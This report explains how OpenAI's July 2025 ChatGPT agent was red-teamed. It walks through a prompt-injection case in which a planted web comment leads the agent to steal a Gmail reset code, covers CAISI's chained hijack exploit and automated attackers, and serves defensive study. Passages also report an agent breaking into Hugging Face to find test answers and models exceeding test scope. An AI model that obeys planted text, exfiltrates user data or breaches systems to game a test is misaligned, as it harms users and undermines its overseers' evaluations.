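# Red-team findings for OpenAI's July 2025 ChatGPT agent

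## What was ChatGPT agent, and who tested it?

ChatGPT agent was a feature of ChatGPT that carried out tasks for users on the web and on a computer of its own. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 and has since withdrawn it. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), gives examples of what subscribers could ask it to do, such as plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or study three competing firms and turn the findings into slides.

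An agent can give a bad answer, as any chat assistant can, but it can also place the wrong order or send the contents of an inbox to a stranger. OpenAI had outside specialists attack ChatGPT agent before release. The main account of their work is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day. A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests and safeguards for a model or product, published alongside it. Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from this report, which was written by the company launching the product.

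### One model on one virtual computer

The agent's model belonged to the same family as o3, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) that OpenAI had released in April 2025. OpenAI gave the agent several tools. It used a visual browser to read web pages from screenshots and to click, scroll and type. It also had a text browser, which suited simpler look-ups and long reading. In a terminal, a window for typed commands, it ran code, analysed data and produced slides and spreadsheets, though OpenAI restricted the terminal's internet access. It could also call some services directly through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

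The agent could also use connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's accounts at other services, such as Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub, and let it read what is there. It could use one to summarise the day's email or find a free slot in a calendar. To let the agent act on such a site, the user had to take over its browser, log in and hand control back. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product's help page, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Cookies remained afterwards, as in an ordinary browser, so a site could stay logged in from one session to the next.

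The agent's tools shared a single virtual computer. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, describes it as a remote environment, separate from the user's own machine. Within one task, the agent could open a page in either browser, download a file from it, alter the file with a terminal command and look at the result in the visual browser, with access to the earlier steps throughout. The model chose the tool at each step. As it worked, the user could follow a running narration, interrupt with new instructions, or stop the task and keep whatever the agent had finished.

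Most of ChatGPT agent's parts came from two earlier OpenAI products. Operator, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* dates to January 2025, ran a browser in the cloud and could fill out forms and place orders. Deep research investigated a question over many steps and wrote a long report. Operator was poor at analysis, while deep research could not use a page's controls to narrow its results or reach anything behind a login. OpenAI had also noticed that many of the jobs people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, so it merged the two and added the terminal and ChatGPT's connectors. In testing, OpenAI compared the agent with two versions of Operator, called Operator 4o and Operator o3.

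### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), a page of release notes, gives the release date as 17 July 2025 for the Pro, Plus and Team plans and 8 August 2025 for Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organisations and education. On 17 July, OpenAI promised Pro users access by the end of the day and Plus and Team users access within the next few days. It was still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Pro subscribers could send the agent 400 messages a month, and other paying users could send 40. Free users had no access. Operator's website stayed up for some weeks and then closed.

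The pre-release tests covered the system as it stood in July 2025. The AI Agent Index entry, compiled later, lists GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 among the available models. The agent of 2026 may therefore have differed from the one the testers attacked, although the list may only show the models available in ChatGPT generally.

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Work as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can stay with a project for hours. OpenAI does not appear to have published the date on which ChatGPT agent was withdrawn. The help page carries an undated notice that the agent is "no longer available", above older text that still lists the plans that include it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announce the retirement of two other products, the Atlas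 browser and group chats, on the day Work launched, but contain no entry for the end of the agent between 18 June and 10 September 2026. The separate notes for business customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, have no such entry between June and 20 August either.

Some subscribers learned that the agent was gone when they could not find it in the menu. On OpenAI's forum, Bradleycooper reported in *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* that the option had vanished from every chat. A support reply said that OpenAI was investigating the agent's availability and that users could meanwhile try calling it up by name, but did not announce a retirement. Later posters in *Agent mode menu disappeared* found that this had stopped working too, and guessed that Work had replaced the agent. One complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site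 required a login. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI gave Work the ability to use some signed-in websites for Plus and Pro subscribers. This evidence suggests that OpenAI removed the agent in the summer of 2026, probably in stages and around the launch of Work, but it does not establish more exact dates.

### The malicious user and the malicious stranger

Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Unlike a benchmark, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, red teaming is adaptive, so testers can see how one attempt failed and try something else.

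The role a red-teamer plays matters a great deal when testing an agent. One role is a malicious user who knowingly asks for something OpenAI forbids, such as help with a biological weapon. Such a user usually tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because it is a single reusable method that gets a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), issued on launch day, invited outside researchers to find one prompt that gets all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions answered.

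In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and to check a calendar and recent emails while doing so. During its research, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. Sending a user's private data to someone who should not have it is called data exfiltration. A planted instruction might also cause the agent to take an action the user never intended or to give a wrong answer.

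A safeguard that works well against one of these attackers can be useless against the other. If the agent asks for confirmation before sending an email, an honest user can catch one that only an attacker wanted, but a malicious user will approve it. OpenAI therefore lists user confirmations as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, but not against harmful requests, for which it lists measures such as training the model to refuse. The agent can also do harm without any attacker, for example by buying the wrong product, and OpenAI reports separate tests for such mistakes.

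OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Its launch post reserves the term for attacks by third parties. But in an automated test in the system card called "prompt injection hijacking", the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model say a phrase that its standing instructions forbid. The launch post's definition is more useful because it distinguishes the attacker from the victim.

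### The testers

OpenAI organised its human red teaming around two risks, prompt injection and biology. For prompt injection, it brought in several unnamed organisations that specialise in cybersecurity testing. They worked in parallel with OpenAI's own red-teamers, who focused on injections that could extract data.

The biological work takes up far more of the system card, partly because OpenAI had decided, as a precaution, to treat the agent as highly capable in that field. Some testers wanted to measure how much the model could help a person if it never refused, since refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI therefore supplied a helpful-only model, a test version trained not to refuse. Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used this version, as did seven individual experts in biosafety and biosecurity, who spent three to five hours each with it. Signature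 Science, which specialises in life-science work relevant to national security, tested what OpenAI calls the pre-mitigation model, the version before the company added its safeguards.

Other testers tried to find out whether a malicious user could get past the safeguards. For this, OpenAI gave members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists, a pre-release version of the product with the refusals and early monitors in place. It is a mistake to confuse the two kinds of results, because a model may have dangerous knowledge that its safeguards block, and getting past a weak safeguard may give a user little that is dangerous.

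Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), also took part. Both had early access to prototypes and attacked the biological safeguards with queries that OpenAI provided. UK AISI could also see information unavailable to ordinary attackers, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI also red-teamed the security of OpenAI's agentic systems, including ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. NIST, the American standards agency, confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI to identify security issues and that UK AISI was a partner in the effort.

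The table covers only organisations. It leaves out the seven individual experts and a group of contractors, trained in sciences other than biology, whom OpenAI recruited through a vendor to act as novices. The AI Agent Index entry names only SecureBio under third-party testing, a considerable undercount.

| Tester | Area | What it was asked to test |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed cybersecurity firms | Prompt injection | Whether a third party's planted instructions could take over the agent |
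| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Biological safeguards | Whether experienced red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates could find universal jailbreaks; other members, without that background, tried out the method for the novice test |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Biological safeguards | Whether jailbreaks could get through the layers of protection, in 40 hours of testing over two weeks |
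| SecureBio | Biological capability | What a helpful-only version knew and could do, compared with earlier models |
| Signature Science | Biological capability | Whether the model without safeguards could help experts design new biological threats |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards | Whether attacks could defeat the model and its monitors, with access to non-public information |
| US CAISI | Biological safeguards; agent security | Whether attacks could defeat the model and its monitors; separately, how secure the agent was as a system |

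## What did joining the tools in one agent change for testers?

Most of ChatGPT agent's tools were familiar from Operator and deep research, but testers now faced a single model that could use all of them in one task and use what it read with one tool when acting with the next. In the system card, OpenAI warns that a prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent "has access to more tools simultaneously".

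A tester can pass every tool individually and still miss the danger of combining them. An agent that only reads restaurant reviews, only reads its user's email, or only opens websites is not alarming. To steal something from the inbox, an attacker needs an agent that does all three in the same task.

### From a restaurant search to a stolen code

In the dinner example on OpenAI's help page, the agent checks the user's calendar and recent emails while it looks for a restaurant. To do this, it needs connectors to the calendar and Gmail, or a browser where the user is already logged in. So far the agent has only the access that the user meant to give it.

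The agent then searches for restaurants with one of its browsers and opens the page with the stranger's comment. The comment contains instructions to find a password reset code in the inbox and send it to the attacker's site. The agent receives the comment as text through the text browser or as part of a screenshot through the visual browser. Either way, the comment enters the same working context as the user's request.

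If the model follows the comment, it next looks through the inbox, which requires only read access. OpenAI's connectors could not send an email or change a file, but that limit gives little protection here, since someone with a reset code can use it to choose a new password and take over an account.

The Gmail connector cannot deliver the code to the attacker, but the agent can use the browser to open the attacker's site and submit the code there. The terminal was a less promising route because OpenAI had restricted its network access. After submitting the code, the agent may resume the dinner task and recommend a good restaurant.

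| Step in the attack | Tool the agent needs | A chatbot with no tools | A browser with no access to the user's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted comment | Text or visual browser | Cannot, unless the user pastes the page into the chat | Can |
| Find the reset code | Gmail connector, or a browser logged in to Gmail | Cannot | Cannot |
| Send the code to the hostile site | Text or visual browser | Cannot | Can open the site, but has no code to send |

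The last column depends on the browser being logged out. Operator users could log in to websites, and *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, shows how a user's data could be stolen through that product. A browser logged in to an email account can by itself read strangers' text, read private messages and contact other sites. This kind of attack therefore predates ChatGPT agent, but the agent's connectors made it easier, because once a user had linked Gmail, the agent could read the inbox in later tasks without anyone logging in again.

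Deep research had the opposite weakness. It read many web pages but had few ways to send data out. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), its tool for running code had no internet access, and the model could not make up web addresses, so an attacker could not have it hide a secret inside one. The card's example of data at risk is an API key, a kind of password for software, that the user had included in the conversation.

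Connectors gave deep research access to far more private data, and limiting the ways it could send data out did not fully protect that data. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* reports that two researchers, Nakibly and Babo, demonstrated an attack through the Gmail connector and thought the same approach would work with Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* explains that the underlying problem is that the agent trusts all its connected sources equally, so it can pass data from one to another.

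### Counting capabilities instead of tools

A month before ChatGPT agent came out, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three capabilities that together make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison argues that language models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, because the user's words and a stranger's words reach the model as one sequence of text.

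One tool can supply more than one of these capabilities. A Gmail connector provides both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email the user. A tester who looks only for malicious web pages would miss attacks that arrive by email.

The number of routes also grows by multiplication. Suppose a user connects Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. An instruction could come in through either of two browsers and make the agent take data from any of the three private stores and send it out through either browser, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes. Emails and shared documents that carry instructions would add more, as would websites where the user is logged in. A tester who has tried only one route has learned little about the others, although they are not all equally serious and one defence may block several of them.

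OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* later described the problem with two parts instead of three: a "source", meaning a way to influence the system, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This covers more attacks than Willison's account, which is about stealing data. An attacker who wants the agent to order the wrong product does not need to read anything private. Switching off every connector would protect the inbox from the dinner attack, but it would not prevent the wrong order.

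Testers also had to consider how model failures could combine with ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's team needed its expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, since a conventional security test could well have dismissed the two flaws as harmless.

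### The chat tests, and why they missed this

OpenAI also ran its usual chat-model tests on the agent. These check whether a model will, when asked, produce forbidden content such as threats, instructions for crimes or encouragement of self-harm. Another model grades each answer, and the score is the share of answers that it does not mark as unsafe.

OpenAI reports that the agent performed about as well as o3 on the older, standard test set. It scored 100% in every category except two concerning personal data, where it scored 99.6% and 98.8%. Because recent models get almost everything right on this set, OpenAI built a harder one from longer conversations that resemble real use. The agent beat o3 in all eleven categories of the harder set. On StrongReject, which adds known jailbreaks to forbidden requests, the two models scored nearly the same.

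| Test and category | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder set: threatening hate | 89.1% | 74.6% |
| Harder set: threatening harassment | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Harder set: personal data | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| StrongReject: non-violent crime | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| StrongReject: violence | 99.1% | 99.5% |

By these figures alone, the agent was a little safer than o3. But OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because it had more tools and would reach more users than Operator had.

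The chat tests measure what a model writes when its user asks for something bad. In the dinner attack, the user asks for something innocent, and the harm comes from a website visit. The final answer doesn't have to contain anything hateful, violent or illegal. A model could therefore score 100% on every chat test and still send the reset code to a thief. OpenAI writes in its explainer on prompt injections that early AI systems held a conversation with one user, whereas a conversation today may include content from many sources, including the internet.

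o3 already had tools. OpenAI's system card for it lists web browsing, Python, file search and memory among its abilities. The agent added a terminal and a visual browser that could operate websites, including ones where the user was logged in. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a post in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the agent the company's first AI with a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal. The comparison with o3 is still useful for forbidden content, but it has very little to do with the new risk.

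### Three product risks and two areas for red teaming

OpenAI organised its work on ChatGPT agent around the same three risks it had used for Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts them by who or what is at fault: the website may be hostile, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the user may ask for something harmful.

OpenAI lists planted instructions first among the risks of ChatGPT agent. The deep research system card had listed two possible harms from them, wrong answers and stolen data. For the agent, OpenAI added a third, actions the user never intended, because the agent can operate websites as well as do research.

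The second is the agent's own mistakes. It might buy the wrong product, or type personal information into an online form where the user did not expect to share it. OpenAI had already tested an early version of Operator, without safeguards, on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

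The third risk is that a user asks for something harmful. The chat tests cover much of this, but an agent can also carry out the request, and OpenAI wrote or refined policies for such actions. The agent was not supposed to gamble, buy regulated goods, transfer money between accounts or find personal data that people expect to stay private.

OpenAI chose two areas for human red teaming, prompt injection and biology. Prompt injection is the first of the three risks, and biological misuse is an especially dangerous part of the third. OpenAI reports no human red-team campaign aimed at the agent's own mistakes or at other harmful requests. For those, it relied mainly on scored tests and a few manual ones. OpenAI does not explain the choice. It probably chose prompt injection because it expected these attacks to do more harm than before, and biology because it had decided to apply its strictest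 biological safeguards to the agent.

This brief was narrower than the ones OpenAI had set for the earlier products. Red-teamers for deep research had looked at privacy, forbidden content and several kinds of dangerous advice, as well as injections and jailbreaks. Concentrating on two areas probably let testers examine each in more depth but left less obvious problems to automated tests, which cover only what their designers thought of.

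Live tools also make red teaming harder. A tester can ask a chatbot for something harmful and read the reply, but an agent might carry out the request. OpenAI advised its external testers for Operator to avoid prompts that could cause real-world harm, and some built mock websites, databases and emails to attack instead. OpenAI acknowledges that their findings may therefore not capture the worst real-world risks. It does not describe equivalent rules for ChatGPT agent, but any responsible test of an agent on the open web faces the same difficulty.

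### When the agent can look up the answers

Browsing caused a different problem for tests of ability. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could solve hard problems in fields such as hacking, but many of the test questions, or their solutions, are on the internet. An agent that finds the answer online gets a high score without showing the skill being tested, which testers call contamination. The main precaution for an ordinary model is to keep the questions and answers out of its training data, but a browsing agent can still find them during the test.

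The OpenAI card for deep research discusses contamination more fully. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. A model that finds a published solution and copies the flag is clearly cheating. It is less clear when the model comes across part of a solution or the challenge's source code without looking for it, or when it searches for a solution and finds one to a different challenge. OpenAI does not count that last case as contamination.

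By then, OpenAI was blocking sites that held answers, building classifiers to estimate how much browsing had inflated the scores, and writing new tests whose answers had never been online. For ChatGPT agent, it often simply switched browsing off. In the system card, OpenAI also flags the tests it knew or suspected were contaminated.

OpenAI let the agent browse the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects. It blocked websites where it had caught models cheating before, and had a second model check everything the tools returned. If the second model found a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, OpenAI marked the attempt wrong. The agent could use a textbook or research paper that happened to contain the answer, as a diligent human could. The agent scored 41.6% under these rules.

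The agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. This was well above earlier models, but *GPT Agent Is Standing By* suggests that web search may explain most of it. The problems were unpublished, so the agent is unlikely to have found the answers online, but it could have looked up useful mathematics. The comparison with o3 was also uneven. According to OpenAI, the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens (small pieces of text) for each answer, while o3 had 100,000 tokens and could run Python scripts but had no browser or terminal.

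Browsing can also lower a score. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the agent got 91.4% right, against 95.4% for o3 with browsing. Checking by hand, OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key, for instance where Wikipedia might be wrong. OpenAI does not say how many such cases it found, so we cannot tell how much of the gap they explain.

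Testing with browsing switched off gives a cleaner measure of what the model can work out, but nobody used the agent that way. An answer the agent finds on an obscure web page is as useful to a criminal as one it reasons out. In biology, where OpenAI did test with browsing, outside experts found that the agent improved on o3 chiefly in tasks that required it to find and combine many sources, an improvement that a test without browsing would have missed.

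*HF hack cartoon* retells a later, more extreme case of the contamination problem. An agent gained access to the wider internet and targeted Hugging Face, a large AI platform where the answers to a test called ExploitGym might have been stored. It got into the company's internal systems. Blocking a list of known websites addresses a much milder form of cheating.

### Hacking and AI research

In OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, the agent performed about as well as its predecessors and fell below the level at which OpenAI would have required special safeguards. The first test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and professional level. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. This standard is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would meet it about 72% of the time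 (1 − 0.9¹²). OpenAI found that the agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on the university challenges and slightly worse on the high-school and professional ones.

The second test used a cyber range, an imitation computer network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI built two of these scenarios. One imitated a small online shop's network, with several connected machines and a store of sensitive data as the target. OpenAI made the other easier, with only two machines. In each scenario, it gave the model either little more than the goal, a rough plan of the attack, or part of the code for it. OpenAI ran 30 attempts on the shop network and 16 on the easier one in each condition.

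No model completed the attack in either scenario with the goal alone or with the rough plan. The agent, o3 and o4-mini all completed both scenarios with high accuracy when given part of the code. OpenAI also tracked how far the failed attempts got. In the shop scenario, the models without help found two of the servers and rarely got further. The agent came up with the name of a user account on the web server more often than the others, but OpenAI attributed this to guessing. In the easier scenario, the agent without help did slightly better than o3 and worse than o4-mini.

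These results are good evidence that the agent was no better a hacker than o3, but weaker evidence that it could not do harm. An agent that fails thirty out of thirty independent attempts could still have a success rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on the agent's ability, since better prompting or supporting software might bring out more. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a review from the AI Lab Watch blog, calls OpenAI's efforts to draw out the model's full ability dubious and says OpenAI never makes clear what result would have worried it.

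OpenAI ran the range tests without browsing, which removed one of the main differences between the agent and o3, so similar scores from two models of the same family are not very surprising. The agent was also the attacker in these tests. They did not measure how easily someone else could take control of it, which is what CAISI investigated.

By 2026, testers using cyber ranges also faced the problem of models going beyond the scope of a test. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had done so in some cases during a routine evaluation that began on 25 July.

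OpenAI also tested whether the agent could speed up AI development. The agent answered 97 multiple-choice questions based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, worked on 477 software problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, tried to reproduce real code changes made by OpenAI staff, and tried to replicate ten published AI papers from scratch. OpenAI found no improvement over earlier models. Browsing did not help the agent replicate the papers, even though the original code was available online.

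## How often could planted instructions take over the agent?

OpenAI tested the agent's resistance to prompt injection in four ways. Every test case contained planted instructions, and the score is the share of cases in which the agent did not follow them. The agent resisted nearly all attacks in the easiest test and about two thirds in the hardest.

| What the model had to do | Tool | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 | Operator 4o |
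|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions and attempts at data theft, in synthetic cases | Text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignore irrelevant instructions, in cases based on red-team findings | Visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Avoid giving away private data already in the conversation | Visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoid fetching private data and giving it away | Visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

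OpenAI tested the text browser on artificially generated examples, while the 95% for the visual browser comes from scenarios that came up during red teaming. Because both the tool and the source of the cases changed, the results don't show that the visual browser was weaker.

The two data-theft tests differ in how much the agent has to do for the attacker. In one, the private data is already in the conversation, perhaps because the user typed it or the agent has just read it, and the agent only has to pass it on. In the other, the agent must first retrieve the data, as with the reset code in the dinner example. All three systems did worse on this second test, even though each extra step gives the model another chance to detect the attack. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it may have chosen attacks that were harder to resist for that test.

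The agent followed irrelevant instructions in 5% of cases, compared with 11% for Operator o3. It did worse than Operator o3 on the other two tests, failing in 22% of cases compared with 20% when the data was already in the conversation, and in 33% compared with 25% when it had to fetch the data. It did better than the older Operator 4o on all three tests.

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator o3 at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting private data, even though it could access more of it. OpenAI had trained the model to resist prompt injection, but that training may have helped most with instructions that were plainly irrelevant to the task. A request for data can look like part of the task, as when a booking page requires an email address, so a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may not detect the attack.

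OpenAI does not give the number of cases in each test, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller differences mean. With 100 separate cases per model, an 8-point gap, such as 67% against 75%, could easily be chance. A gap of that size would need about 250 cases per model to reach the usual 95% level of statistical significance, and the gap between 78% and 80% would need about 3,200. Somewhat fewer would be enough if OpenAI ran the models on the same cases, as it probably did. The 2-point gap is best treated as a tie. The 8-point gap deserves more attention, but it could still be partly noise.

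### Why 67% is not an attack rate

Every case in the test contained an attack, but most of what an agent reads in ordinary use contains none, so the lowest score doesn't mean that a third of the agent's users could expect to lose data. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one task in 10,000 runs into a data-theft instruction as effective as those in the test. If the model follows a third of them, about one task in 30,000 leads to an attempt to send data out, which other safeguards might still block. The real rate would have depended on how many attackers thought the agent was worth targeting.

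The cases were also hard on purpose. Red-teamers look for attacks that work, so a test based on their findings contains many more effective attacks than a random sample of malicious web pages would. OpenAI describes the data-theft tests as similar to the one based on red-team scenarios, though it does not say exactly where their cases came from. Scores on such tests depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases, so OpenAI could have raised 67% to 90% by adding enough easy cases, without changing the agent.

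The 33% failure rate may understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can try repeatedly, keep whatever works and use it on many people. If each attempt independently had a 33% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − 0.67³). Even if the model resisted 95% of attempts, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen independent attempts.

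Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has resisted one attack is likely to resist a similar one. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case, but in some scenarios all of them evidently failed.

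OpenAI reports each of its four scores as a single percentage and does not say how many attempts the attacker had in each case.

### What the other safeguards might add

OpenAI says the four scores measure "only the model's behavior" and leave out the agent's other defences. In the real product, automated monitors and filters could catch an attack even if the model followed the planted instruction. OpenAI could update these quickly when it learned of a new attack, without retraining the model. User confirmations could stop some of the attacks that the monitors and filters missed.

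In a separate measurement by OpenAI, the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about as often as Operator 4o (90.8%) and Operator o3 (92.1%). OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

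These numbers cannot be combined with the 67% because OpenAI publishes no catch rate for the monitors. The failure rate on that test would have fallen from 33% to about 3% if the monitors had caught nine tenths of the attacks that fooled the model, but only to about 17% if they had caught half. OpenAI also publishes no score for the system as a whole.

Safeguards can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent of a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure alone would have greatly overstated how exposed users were. Anthropic used its own tests, though, so we can't assume that OpenAI's safeguards made as much difference.

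Confirmations probably help less against data theft than against unwanted purchases. A purchase has an obvious point at which the agent should ask, whereas private data can leak in a routine step such as filling in a form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, run with and without a policy that told the model when to ask for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra leaked data less often to begin with, and the policy made practically no difference to its leaks (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). OpenAI did not design these as prompt-injection tests, but the same weakness would matter when an attacker is after data.

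### What CAISI found in the released product

CAISI tested the whole product with its safeguards in place. Its team used early access from OpenAI to learn how ChatGPT agent was built. After the launch, the team attacked the version customers were using. OpenAI calls the collaboration a preliminary step into a new kind of red teaming.

CAISI's attack combined two previously unknown software flaws, which had at first looked useless, with a hijacking of the agent. OpenAI has not published the technical details. In general, an agent already working inside a system may be able to reach flaws that an outsider can't, so an attacker who can steer it with planted text doesn't have to break in from outside.

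The complete attack worked about 50% of the time. It could let a sophisticated attacker control the session's computer and pose as the user on logged-in websites, which is much worse than leaking a single password reset code. An attacker with that much control might not need to act through the agent, so the agent's requests for confirmation before purchases would probably have given the user little protection.

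The damage had some limits, because the attacker would have controlled a remote computer rather than the user's own, and only for one session. The 50% success rate is also uncertain because OpenAI does not say how many times CAISI ran the attack. Five successes in ten runs would be consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, while fifty in a hundred would narrow the range to between 40% and 60%. The exact rate hardly matters for a security flaw this serious, since an attack that works one time in five is still well worth attempting.

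CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day of the report. Customers had already been using the vulnerable system, and OpenAI does not say for how long. It does not report that any real attacker used the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details, so the success rate and the speed of the fix rest on OpenAI's account.

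CAISI's team also used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws. As OpenAI notes, this is an example of AI's value for security testing, but an attacker with a subscription could have had some of the same help.

### Why the model scores could not reveal this

None of OpenAI's four tests covered the software around the model, so the two software flaws would have remained even if the agent had scored 99% on all of them. But the attack depended on hijacking the agent, so it would probably have failed more often against a more resistant model.

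The model scores also don't measure how much an attacker gains. Every time the model follows a planted instruction, it counts as one failure, but the consequences depend on what the agent can reach and what other flaws the system has. CAISI showed that one successful injection could lead to control of a computer, which nobody could have inferred from the scores.

CAISI's attack also got past several AI-based protections. This is a serious problem for attempts to make a weak model safe by adding layers. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if the safeguards are similar models with similar blind spots, an attack that fools one will often fool the rest, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten. OpenAI does not say which protections CAISI defeated or how, but a success rate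 of about 50% against the complete system is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful calculation, at least for attackers this skilled.

CAISI's work has the opposite weakness. It found one way to take over the agent but doesn't show how many others there were. OpenAI has since fixed that one, so the 50% success rate can't be used to judge whether a later model is better or worse. The model scores allow that comparison, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

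In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers about the risks of combining AI outputs with the functions of ordinary software (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). The request excluded flaws that agents share with any other program. CAISI's own attack on ChatGPT agent had needed both kinds of weakness, so they may be hard to separate in practice.

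### Automated attackers

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had stopped relying mainly on people to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to fool the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker proposed an injection, ran it against a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and repeated this several times before settling on a final attack. It had an advantage over ordinary attackers, who cannot read the agent's full reasoning.

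It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company still wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

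In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a stronger attacker. OpenAI trained this attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, a method in which opposing models improve by competing. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defending models earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. Rewarding the finished task matters because a model that refuses to do anything is safe from injections but useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

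OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios held out from training. The target was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released some months after ChatGPT agent. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made, and a program can make far more attempts than a person.

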